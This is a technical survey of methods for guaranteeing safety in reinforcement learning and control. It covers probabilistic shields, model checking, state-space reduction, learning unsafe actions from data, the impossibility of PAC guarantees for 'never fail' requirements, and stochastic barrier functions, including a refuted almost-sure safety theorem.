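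Some probabilistic shields keep the total risk within a limit, usually by blocking more actions than necessary. One design by Heck and colleagues assumes the worst case for every path the machine didn't take, and in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a classical shield. Another learns from records of earlier runs and allows more actions over time. Its guarantee holds if the shield changes only between runs, but can fail if it changes during one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves that its shield keeps the risk within a chosen bound.

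These calculations depend on the actual probabilities, so an error that does not change the safe set can still change which actions the shield allows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by using a range for each probability, and it can assume the worst values in that range. The machine may still reach a state where no action is safe enough, and the shield then allows only actions close to the safest one.

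### What model checkers do

Engineers usually leave these calculations to a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model and a requirement and calculates the probability of meeting the requirement. PRISM and Storm are two widely used ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains the process. The user describes the model in a compact language, and the tool generates the states and transitions and solves a set of equations to find the probability. It can also return the policy that achieves that probability. For the junction, an engineer would ask for the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the collision state.

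The main example is a children's board game with 22,469 states, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best policy wins with probability 0.6314. If the probability of each face of the die can lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of being exactly 1/6, the best achievable probability of winning ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961. The answer to whether an event happens with probability one would not change, because every face remains possible throughout that range.

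Storm's default precision is $10^{-6}$, and a numerical calculation with an error of that size can't distinguish a collision risk of $10^{-10}$ from zero. A claim of almost-sure safety should instead rest on a search of the possible transitions, which PRISM and Storm can use to find states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, without rounding.

### How the number of states grows

The safe-set procedure is fast for the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. One object on a grid of 1,000 cells has 1,000 possible positions. Five objects have

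$$1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$$

joint positions. Storing a single bit for each, just to record whether it is safe, would take 125 terabytes. If each object can also have any of ten speeds, the number of states rises to $10^{20}$.

The transitions take up even more space. Suppose a robot and four carts can each stay where they are or move to one of four neighbouring cells. The robot has five actions, and each can lead to $5^4 = 625$ arrangements of the carts, which makes 3,125 transitions from a typical joint position. At 16 bytes per transition, a computer with a terabyte of memory could hold the transitions for about 20 million joint positions, or one fifty-millionth of the total. In practice, model checkers can become much slower when a model no longer fits in memory, according to recent studies cited in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026).

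Analysing the robot with one cart at a time can give a false proof, although it needs only a million joint positions for each pair. In a narrow corridor, a robot can back away from one cart approaching from either end, but it cannot escape two carts closing in from both ends.

### Making the model smaller

A safer way to save space is to merge states that behave identically, which is called bisimulation minimisation. It doesn't change the answer, but the savings vary widely. Volk and colleagues removed 95% of the states in the board game. In *UMB*, a paper on a shared file format for model checkers, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) reduced a model of an attack on Bitcoin from 11,475 states to 7,551, generating and shrinking it in under three seconds. These demonstration models don't show the limits of the tools, but they are tiny compared with $10^{15}$ states. For almost-sure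 safety, a designer can merge more aggressively, because merged states need the same possible transitions but can differ in their probabilities.

Storm can also store a model as a decision diagram, which is more compact when the transitions follow regular, repeated patterns. For the board game, a diagram with 946 nodes represents all 44,954 transitions.

The largest reductions in model size can come from leaving out details that don't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that earns a reward for each pick-up and drop-off. The full model has to record which of these the taxi has completed, but this record doesn't affect whether the taxi can hit another car. With 40 stops, dropping the record shrinks the model by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. In their experiments, the part of the model relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude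 smaller than the whole.

A tool can also explore only part of the model. If the policy is fixed, the tool needs to check only the states that policy can reach, but the proof doesn't cover other policies. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) computes the shield while the machine is running and considers only states the machine could reach in the near future. This saves a lot of memory, but as with any short horizon, the machine must also be certain to end in a safe set.

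Designers can also use a coarser grid. Each large cell stands for many exact positions, and the model must include a transition to every cell that the machine could reach from any of them. Some of these transitions will be impossible from the machine's actual position, so the result is cautious but valid.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a robot arm that had learned movements from human demonstrations. The team divided the position and velocity of the arm's tip into cells and allowed for disturbances up to a fixed size. In 300 simulated trials the arm never hit an obstacle, while under a competing method based on barrier functions it collided in 18% of trials. Thirteen of the 300 trials still failed, mostly because the arm ran out of time or exceeded its joint limits. The model tracked only the tip of the arm,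 so the proof did not cover the joints.

Adding the joints would make the model much larger. With 20 cells for each quantity, the tip's three coordinates and three velocities give 64 million states, while an angle and a speed for each of the arm's seven joints would give about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$.

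## Learning the unsafe actions from data, and the limits of that proof

The safe-set procedure requires a list of every possible transition, which nobody has for many machines. An engineer may have only the machine itself, or a simulator too complicated to analyse. A learning algorithm can then try actions, record which ones do harm, and work back to the earlier actions that made the harm possible. In a finite MDP, such an algorithm will, with probability one, eventually find every unsafe action. But confirming that it has found them all requires a lower bound $\rho$ on the probability of every possible transition, and the data do not contain that bound.

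### Marking actions as unsafe

In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) proposed giving the learner the damage signal $d$ (1 for a harmful step, 0 otherwise) alongside the usual reward. Castellano and colleagues later worked out how long this kind of learning takes.

For each state $s$ and action $a$, the learner stores a barrier value $B(s,a)$, which starts at 0. (This table is separate from the barrier functions that certify continuous motion.) Whenever the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, the learner makes the update

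$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

The logarithm is 0 after a harmless step and minus infinity after a harmful one. A barrier value therefore drops to minus infinity if the step does harm or if the next state has no action left with a value of 0, and it stays there. The learner does not average over events, because a single harmful event is enough to prove that harm is possible.

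In the delivery robot example, driving fast at the junction causes a skid with probability 0.001, and one skid in ten ends in a collision. The first collision sets the value of steering out of a skid to minus infinity. The robot has no other action in a skid, so the next skid sets the value of driving fast to minus infinity too. Driving slowly never causes a skid and keeps its value of 0.

If the damage signal is correct, the learner never rules out a safe action. A faulty bumper switch that reports a collision that didn't happen would remove a safe action permanently. A missed collision is more dangerous, because the unsafe action stays available. Even with perfect sensors, a value of 0 partway through training means only that the learner has not yet found a reason to rule the action out, so any errors left in the table are unsafe actions that are still allowed.

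Castellano and colleagues also prove that the learner can find the barrier values without knowing the rewards. It can then search only among actions whose barrier value is 0, using an ordinary method such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. If a hospital switches its robot from carrying medicines to carrying laundry, the engineers have to change the reward but can keep the barrier values, provided the robot moves the same way with its new load.

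The experiment used a simulated robot moving at 0.5 m/s in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. A grid of positions, headings and actions gave 28,224 state-action pairs, and the learner built its table of barrier values over two million episodes. An agent restricted to the remaining actions then reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes reached it in only 49 of 100. This comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the barrier values and the crashes during them. The theorem also covers only finite MDPs, while the simulated robot moves continuously, so the 100 successes are evidence that the grid was fine enough but not a proof.

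### The harm that training requires

Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe events are unavoidable during this training. The learner starts with no knowledge of the machine, and harm is its only evidence that an action is unsafe. The method limits exposure, which is the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows.

The simplest case is a single state with several actions. If an action does harm with probability $\mu$, the learner tries it $1/\mu$ times on average before the first harmful event, and then drops it. With three unsafe actions whose probabilities of harm are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the expected exposure is

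$$10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$$

tries, but only three of them do harm. The rarest harm accounts for nine-tenths of the exposure.

In a larger model, each state-action pair still causes harm at most once, because the learner then stops using it. But if a robot has 100,000 pairs and 1% of them can cause harm directly, training could involve up to 1,000 crashes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a real robot working near stairs.

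A designer can reduce the harm by defining damage as an earlier and milder event. If any skid counts as damage, the robot at the junction rules out fast driving at its first skid, which comes after 1,000 fast crossings on average and has only a 10% chance of ending in a collision. However, the robot also loses any action that can cause a skid but never a crash.

Unsafe actions are easier to learn when no harm is tolerated, because one harmful event is enough to rule an action out. If the designer accepts actions that do harm up to 10% of the time, one event is not enough, and the learner has to estimate a rate. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which adds up the evidence after each try and stops when it is strong enough. The designer must set a margin between acceptable and unacceptable rates, and accept that the test will sometimes reject a good action. If the test has to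 separate rates above 10% from rates of 5% or less, and may reject a good action up to 5% of the time, their formula gives an upper bound of 146 tries on average to detect a bad action. With zero tolerance, an action that does harm 10% of the time is ruled out after ten tries on average.

### How long the learning takes

Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples before the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

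$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $L$ is the lag, the longest delay before the harm from an unsafe action can appear. $L$ is found by sorting states into layers. The first layer contains the states where every action can do harm immediately. The second contains the states where every action can lead to the first, and so on until no more states qualify. $L$ is the number of layers. At the junction, only the skid state belongs to a layer, so $L$ is 1.

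With 100,000 state-action pairs and a lag of 10, the bound is about $12.7\text{ million}/\rho$ samples. Collecting that many at 10 samples a second would take about 4 years if $\rho$ is 0.01, and about 40,000 years if $\rho$ is one in a million. A simulator producing a million samples a second would need 21 minutes in the first case and nearly five months in the second.

These limits apply to an average, so a designer who wants more confidence needs more samples. Keeping the chance of an unfinished table to at most $\delta$ multiplies the bound by $1 + \log(1/\delta)$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the factor is 14.8, which turns 4 years into nearly 60. The same expression also limits the expected exposure, because the number of unsafe actions cannot exceed the total number of actions.

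The researchers call their bound "admittedly loose", because the proof treats every transition that reveals danger as if it had the smallest probability and analyses a slower version of the algorithm. For the junction, with four state-action pairs, the formula gives about 12,900 samples, while the exact expected number is 3,040. The proof also wrongly uses $\log(n+1)$ as an upper bound on $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, when it is a lower bound. This error makes their bound for a single state slightly too small, but the bound for MDPs is loose enough to remain true.

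A more serious limitation is that the analysed algorithm can sample any state and action. An engineer can start a simulator in the middle of a skid as often as necessary, but a real robot has to wait for skids to happen. At the junction, it would need 10,000 fast crossings on average before its first collision, and another 1,000 before the next skid, which would rule out fast driving.

Castellano and colleagues argue that learning what is safe takes far fewer samples than learning what is best. Finding a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible takes a number of samples per pair that grows with $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^8$. The matching quantity for safety, $(L+1)/\rho$, is only 1,100 when the lag $L$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.01. But it rises to $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ if $\rho$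 is one in a billion, so the argument holds only for machines whose dangers are fairly common.

### Sauté RL and the finite penalty

Some designers allow a fixed amount of damage per run and require the machine to stay within that budget with probability one. Castellano and colleagues show that a policy for this requirement has to keep track of the damage already done. In their example, going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a budget of five, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, so the machine has to count its left moves.

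A policy without memory can meet a limit of five units on average by going left with probability 5/6 at each step, but it then exceeds five units in about a third of runs.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the machine's state as a variable $z$, so that existing learning algorithms can use it. This variable starts at the full budget, and each step subtracts that step's safety cost. (The general version also discounts later costs, but this was turned off in the experiments.) The learner's cost is the ordinary cost of the task while $z$ is at least zero, and becomes infinite if $z$ falls below zero. Any policy with a finite expected cost must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

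Ordinary learning algorithms cannot calculate with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues replace it with a large number $n$, which they state solves the original problem "only approximately". A finite penalty multiplied by a small enough probability is a small expected penalty. Suppose driving fast saves the robot at the junction two seconds per crossing, a collision carries a total penalty of 10,000 seconds, and each fast crossing has a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision. The expected penalty is one second, so the learner chooses to drive fast. A penalty of 100,000 seconds would make it drive slowly. But if the risk were one in a million, even that penalty would add only a tenth of a second, and the learner would drive fast again.

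In a finite MDP, some penalty is large enough to exclude every unsafe policy, but its size depends on how small the probability of harm can be, and so on the unknown $\rho$. The barrier table instead uses minus infinity to mark an action as unsafe, and the learner never has to weigh it against a reward.

Raising the penalty without limit does not work in practice either. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that increasing $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Such runs became more common at 10,000 and 100,000, though the differences were small. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in that task lie between 0 and 1.

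The method is easy to add to existing software, and a policy trained with many different budgets can handle a new one without retraining. It does not prevent violations during training. The published implementation divides by the budget, so it would need changes to handle a budget of zero, the case that matches almost-sure safety.

Sootla and colleagues describe a policy as safe with probability one when its test runs stayed within the budget. Each test had 100 runs, so a test without violations shows only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3%. In a harder set of simulated navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget.

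### Two machines that a million samples cannot separate

Imagine two machines that look identical. One never fails, and the other fails with probability $10^{-9}$ at each step. An engineer who takes a million samples from the second machine sees a failure with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.001.$$

In the other 99.9% of cases, the data are exactly what the first machine would have produced. But over an unlimited run the second machine fails almost surely, as does any machine with a constant risk above zero at each step. At ten steps a second, the failure comes after about three years on average.

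More samples help with this pair of machines, but any finite number of samples can still miss a failure whose probability is small enough. Among ten billion samples, a failure with probability $10^{-9}$ would almost certainly appear, but one with probability $10^{-13}$ almost certainly would not.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) states this difficulty as a theorem about a standard guarantee called PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct" learning in an MDP. The learner proposes a new policy after every sample, and the designer chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an error probability $p$. The learner is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-p$, at most $N$ of its proposals are worse than the best policy by more than $\epsilon$. The number $N$ may depend on $\epsilon$, $p$, the size of the model and the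 length of the requirement, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

Such learners exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety requirements, where a policy's value is its probability of staying safe forever.

The proof uses a machine with two options, like a robot that can stay on platform A or move permanently to platform B. In one version of the world, A never gives way and B gives way with some tiny probability at each step. In the other version, the platforms' risks are swapped. A policy that is nearly always safe in one version is nearly always fatal in the other, so for any tolerance below one half, no policy is good enough in both.

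Suppose a PAC-MDP learner exists with $p = 0.1$ and some number $N$. We can make the chance of a collapse so small that $2N+1$ samples show none with probability at least 0.9. In each world, the learner must then see no collapse and also make mostly good proposals, with probability at least 0.8. Without a collapse, the data are the same in both worlds, so the learner would have to make mostly proposals that suit the first world with probability at least 0.8, and mostly proposals that suit the second with probability at least 0.8. These two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6, and no such learner can exist.

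This argument does not apply to discounted rewards, which give little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure risk of $10^{-9}$ per step lowers the total value of a steady reward by only about one part in ten million, so a learner that misses the risk still ends up close to the best policy. When the goal is to stay safe forever, the same risk reduces the probability of success from 1 to 0.

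At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a more general result in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). It covers requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A PAC-MDP guarantee is possible for such a requirement if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run meets it. A guarantee is therefore possible for "do not collide in the next 100 steps" but not for "never collide". This holds even if the learner has a simulator and can sample any state.

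Yang and colleagues also show how the necessary number of samples depends on the hidden probability. In their example, one rare transition of probability $q$ distinguishes two worlds, and a learner that may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$ needs at least

$$\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-q)}$$

samples. For $q = 10^{-9}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2.3 billion. They ran several existing algorithms with $q$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as $q$ fell.

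Switching to a finite horizon makes learning possible but weakens the guarantee. The learner finds a policy whose probability of success is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's, where $\epsilon > 0$. If the best policy is certain to avoid a collision for 100 steps, the learned one might still collide with probability up to $\epsilon$.

The impossibility theorems do not contradict the bound of Castellano and colleagues, because the bound depends on $\rho$ and a PAC-MDP guarantee is not allowed to. For any particular machine, the barrier learner finishes after a finite number of samples, with probability one. But an engineer who does not know $\rho$ cannot calculate that number, or tell from the table whether the learner has found every danger.

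### What a known smallest probability makes possible

The theorems no longer apply if the engineer knows $\rho$, the smallest positive probability. The hidden collapse in the proof then cannot be arbitrarily rare, so enough tries without a collapse rule it out with high confidence. Alur and colleagues point to existing algorithms that use $\rho$ in this way to give PAC guarantees.

The test itself is simple. Try every action in every state $n$ times, record the transitions, and run the safe-set procedure on the record. The procedure does not need every transition. For each unsafe pair it needs one that reveals the danger, either by doing harm or by leading to a state that the procedure has already removed. A transition of probability at least $\rho$ stays hidden through $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-\rho)^n$. With 100,000 pairs and a total error probability of $10^{-6}$, the requirement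 is

$$100{,}000 \times (1-\rho)^n \le 10^{-6}.$$

For $\rho = 0.001$, about 25,300 tries per pair are enough, or 2.5 billion samples in total. Collecting them would take 8 years at 10 a second, or 42 minutes in a simulator that produces a million a second.

The engineer needs somewhat more data to observe every possible transition. For a model with 10,000 states and 10 actions, a formula by Castellano and colleagues gives about 35,200 tries per pair. This can be reduced slightly because, if each possible transition has probability at least $\rho$, a pair can have at most $1/\rho$ of them, however many states the model has. Here that limit is 1,000 transitions per pair, so about 32,200 tries per pair are enough.

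Raising the confidence of such a test takes relatively few extra tries. Reducing the total error from one in a million to one in a billion adds only about 6,900 tries per pair. Lowering $\rho$ takes far more, because the number of tries grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is one in a million, each pair needs 25 million tries, and the time needed rises from 8 years to 8,000.

The engineer should also stop trying a pair once it has caused harm. Otherwise, an action that leads to a crash one time in ten would cause about 2,500 crashes during the test.

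### Where the number could come from

The theory takes as given a number $\rho$ such that every transition has probability either zero or above $\rho$. For a real machine, it is hard to see how anyone would establish such a number. Data cannot supply it, because the rarest transition in the record shows nothing about those that have not happened yet. After $n$ tries without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$, but cannot rule out a probability between zero and $\rho$.

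For the same reason, ordinary reliability figures can't justify $\rho$. They give an upper bound on how often a part fails, while $\rho$ requires a lower bound. A supplier may show that a brake fails at most once in a million stops, but justifying $\rho$ would require showing that the brake, if it can fail at all, fails at least that often. Every improvement that makes a failure rarer without making it impossible also lowers $\rho$ and lengthens the test.

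Nothing warns the engineer if the value of $\rho$ is wrong. Suppose an engineer assumes $\rho = 0.001$ and runs the 25,300 tries per pair, but one action has a failure probability of one in a million. The test misses that failure 97.5% of the time, yet its stated error probability is still $10^{-6}$. A machine that then used the action ten times a second would fail after about 28 hours on average.

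In a simulator, the designers choose the random events and can read $\rho$ from the code, but it can still be small. If each step draws the floor's friction, the load and the sensor error independently from lists of 100 equally likely values, each combination has a probability of one in a million. Merging outcomes that have the same effect on safety raises $\rho$. The result is then sound for the simulator, but no number of simulated samples can show whether the real machine has the same possible transitions.

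Engineers testing a physical machine can create rare conditions deliberately, for example by wetting the floor or disconnecting a sensor. The probability of a skid on a wet floor may be 0.1 even if wet floors are very unusual. Creating the conditions makes the test much shorter, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

A designer could instead give up the claim of zero risk and treat $\rho$ as a tolerance, accepting any danger with a probability below it. But a tolerance of 0.001 per decision is too high for a machine that makes ten decisions a second, because the machine could fail within two minutes on average. Lowering the tolerance to one in a billion would require about 25 billion tries per pair.

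### Other kinds of prior knowledge

An engineer may also know which transitions are possible without knowing their probabilities. Alur and colleagues mention an algorithm that starts from the list of possible transitions and learns only the probabilities. This is useful when the best achievable probability of meeting a requirement lies strictly between 0 and 1, but for almost-sure safety the list alone is enough. Yang and colleagues describe a more modest option, in which the learner runs for a fixed time and then produces a bound on how far its policy might be from the best one. In the worst case that bound is 1, which is no guarantee.

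*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaced $\rho$ with the recurrence time $T$, which measures how quickly the machine settles into its long-run behaviour. Under a fixed policy, a machine with finitely many states eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For a small number $\epsilon$, $T$ is the number of steps after which the machine has visited every state of such a group twice, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest such value over all policies that depend only on the current state.

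The algorithm labels a state-action pair "known" once it has sampled the pair a set number of times. It assumes that every unknown pair leads straight to success, calculates the best policy under that assumption, and follows the policy for $T$ steps. The assumption steers the algorithm towards pairs it has not sampled enough. The algorithm stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's chance of meeting the requirement is within $6\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the size of the model, $T$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, so this is a PAC guarantee, given $T$.

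The guarantee is much weaker than almost-sure safety. In one experiment, a simulated agent on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells without falling into a trap. The model had 12 states and 4 actions, and Perez and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and $\delta$ to 0.1. With these values, their formula requires about 71 million samples for each state-action pair and guarantees a success probability only within 0.3 of the best possible. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it produced was optimal, so the researchers suggest that the formula may require far more samples than necessary.

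An engineer who knows $\rho$ can calculate an upper limit on $T$, but the limit can be far larger than $T$ itself. The grid had a recurrence time of 19 steps, but with a smallest probability of 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 20 billion. Knowing $T$ directly is therefore far more useful than knowing only $\rho$.

Knowing $T$ for a real machine is not obviously easier, because rare failures affect it too. If a platform collapses with probability $10^{-9}$ per step, a robot that stays on it settles into its long-run behaviour only after it falls, so for $\epsilon = 0.05$ the recurrence time $T$ is about three billion steps. An engineer who watched the robot for a day and put $T$ at a few thousand steps would have assumed, without evidence, that such a rare collapse was impossible.

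## Proving safety for continuous motion under noise

The methods described so far need a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Dividing them into cells soon produces too many states, so control theorists look for a barrier function that certifies a safe set directly. The proof is short when there is no noise. For motion under Gaussian noise, a published theorem incorrectly stated that controllers of ordinary strength could guarantee safety with probability one.

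### Barrier functions without noise

Choose a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the machine has an action that achieves

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it. Even if $h$ always falls as fast as the condition permits, it equals $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ after time $t$, which is never zero. A controller that always meets the condition therefore keeps the machine in the safe set for ever.

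Suppose the courier robot rolls towards the top stair at speed $v$, is a distance $p$ from the edge, and can brake at up to $b = 2$ m/s². The distance $p$ is not a barrier function. At 1 m/s and 10 cm from the edge, $p$ is still positive, but the robot needs 25 cm to stop. A better choice is

$$h = p - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Full braking keeps this $h$ constant, so the robot always has an action that meets the condition. Some algebra turns the condition into a limit on acceleration, $a \le b(\gamma h/v - 1)$. One metre from the edge at 1 m/s, $h$ is 0.75 m. With $\gamma = 1$ per second the robot must already brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, while with $\gamma = 2$ it may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². When $h$ reaches zero it must brake fully in either case.

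Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function like $p$ a candidate, and calls it a barrier function only if it provably meets the condition with the forces available to the machine. Most of the effort goes into that proof, and Kim finds that engineers often skip it. Some state a theorem for machines with momentum and then test it on a model that obeys velocity commands instantly. Such a model can stop immediately, so even a simple distance check would prevent collisions with fixed obstacles.

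### The theorem and its counterexample

The usual model of continuous noise is Brownian motion, a random path whose displacement after time $t$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 t$. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended barrier functions to machines that such noise disturbs. Because $h$ now moves randomly, Clark's condition for a "zero" barrier function uses its average rate of change, $\mu$:

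$$\mu \ge -h.$$

The theorem stated that a controller meeting this condition at all times keeps the machine in the safe set for ever with probability one.

Clark later helped to refute it. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Oswin So, Andrew Clark and Chuchu Fan, 2023) considers a machine with no controller, whose position $x$ is pure Brownian motion. The safe set is $x \ge 0$, and $h = x$. The average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is greater than $-h$ whenever $h$ is positive, so the condition holds. According to the theorem, the machine never crosses zero.

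If the process starts 1 unit above the boundary at zero and $\sigma = 1$, its position at time 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is below zero with probability 16%. A path that has touched zero is equally likely to be above or below it later, so the probability of having crossed by time 1 is twice as large, about 32%. The crossing probability rises to 92% by time 100 and tends to 1 over time.

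A controller that meets the condition can make the machine less safe. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) analyse a controller that moves the machine towards the boundary at a speed proportional to the distance remaining. Without noise, the machine gets ever closer but never reaches the boundary. With the same noise and starting point as above, and a speed equal to the distance, it crosses by time 1 with probability 58%.

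### The gap in the induction

Clark picks a small level $\theta$ and divides time into spells when $h$ is below $\theta$ and spells when it is above. He then constructs a simpler random process that is unlikely to fall far, and aims to show that $h$ never drops below it. If $h$ is not below this process at the start of a spell, it is not below it at the end. By induction, this holds for each spell in turn.

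The induction covers all of time only if the spells do. A Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often in any interval immediately afterwards, however short. Clark and Fan prove that, as a result, all the crossing times in their counterexample are the same moment with probability one. The spells therefore cover only the time up to the first crossing, and the induction proves nothing about what happens afterwards.

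Clark and Fan list five later papers that relied on the guarantee, including work by Pereira and colleagues on optimal control with neural networks, by Song and colleagues on networks of machines, and by Vahs and Tumova on robots whose position is uncertain. In the original paper, Clark also used the theorem to derive results for machines with momentum and for machines with noisy sensors. A simulation of several agents avoiding one another had appeared to confirm the method. A reviewer who sees "safe with probability one" in a paper on noisy systems should check whether the proof depends on this theorem.

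### How hard the controller must push

A second kind of barrier function in Clark's paper does give safety with probability one. A reciprocal barrier function, such as $B = 1/h$, becomes infinite at the boundary, and the controller has to limit its average growth so that it stays finite. Clark's proof used the same faulty induction here too. So, Clark and Fan could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result another way. For $B = 1/h$, the condition is

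$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2\alpha(h),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the strength of the noise in $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the boundary the last term vanishes, and the controller has to push inwards at a rate of about $\sigma^2/h$, which has no upper limit.

An unlimited push is not enough by itself, because it must also grow fast enough. So, Clark and Fan study pushes of the form

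$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{c}{h^p}.$$

If $p$ is less than 1 and the noise does not fade, the machine reaches the boundary with positive probability. For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and a push of $1/\sqrt{h}$, a machine that starts 1 unit away has a 9% chance of ever reaching the boundary. If $p = 1$, the machine never reaches the boundary provided $c$ is at least 1/2, and if $p$ is greater than 1, any positive $c$ is enough. The distance between a fixed point and a particle wandering at random in a plane behaves exactly like $h$ with $p = 1$ and $c = 1/2$. Such a particle almost surely never hits the point, although a particle wandering on a line almost surely hits any given point on it.

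Real motors and brakes cannot supply this push. Suppose noise moves a robot by about 10 cm in a second ($\sigma = 0.1$ in metres and seconds), and the robot can move away from an edge at up to 0.2 m/s. The smallest sufficient push, $\sigma^2/(2h)$, is 0.05 m/s at 10 cm from the edge, 0.5 m/s at 1 cm and 5 m/s at 1 mm. Within 2.5 cm of the edge, the robot cannot move away fast enough. A digital controller also acts only at intervals. If it updates 100 times a second, noise typically moves the robot by 1 cm between updates, however strong its motors are.

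Even when the robot's push is limited, the risk can be small. If the robot always moves away from the edge at its top speed $u$, its chance of ever reaching the edge from a distance $h_0$ is $e^{-2uh_0/\sigma^2}$, which agrees with a bound by Nishimura and Hoshino. The chance is 1.8% from 10 cm and about 6 in a million from 30 cm. However, the robot must keep moving away for ever. If its work brings it back towards the edge, it takes the risk again on each visit and eventually falls.

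*Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion* (Wang, Teter and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that explains why the requirement is so severe. For smooth systems, a machine can stay in a set for ever with probability one under Brownian noise exactly when it could do so against an opponent who pushes in the same directions as the noise with unlimited force. The paper's own method calculates a push that holds a machine inside a bounded region. For a strip from $-1$ to $1$ with $\sigma = 1$, the push towards the centre is $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\tan(\tfrac{\pi x}{2})$, which is about 10 at a distance of 0.1 from the wall and 100 at 0.01. The paper claims that no controller exists if the machine cannot produce the calculated push, but a push twice as hard also works, so failing this test does not prove the task impossible.

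The exception is noise that fades to nothing at the boundary. A modest push away from the boundary can then be enough to keep the robot safe. Wheel slip may fade this way if the robot slows down as it approaches, but wind and floor vibration do not.

### Assuming a limit on the disturbance

An engineer who wants a permanent guarantee can assume that no disturbance exceeds some fixed size. The engineer then tracks the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time under disturbances within that limit. If the reachable set never includes an unsafe state, the machine is surely safe, whatever the probabilities of the disturbances.

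Take a robot that drives down a corridor with 0.3 m of clearance on each side. Once a second it measures its sideways offset $y$ from the centre line and steers to halve it, while a disturbance $w$ shifts it by up to 0.1 m:

$$y_{k+1} = \tfrac12 y_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1.$$

If the robot starts in the centre, its offset can be at most 0.1 m after one second, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three. This bound approaches 0.2 m but never exceeds it, because halving 0.2 and adding 0.1 gives 0.2 again. The robot therefore never touches a wall at these one-second checks, but a full proof must also cover its motion between them.

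With more quantities to track, the reachable set becomes a complicated shape, so engineers enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box or an ellipsoid. The simpler shape includes extra states, which make the result more cautious but still valid, just as extra transitions do in a finite model. A moving car can run the same calculation on board for each new manoeuvre.

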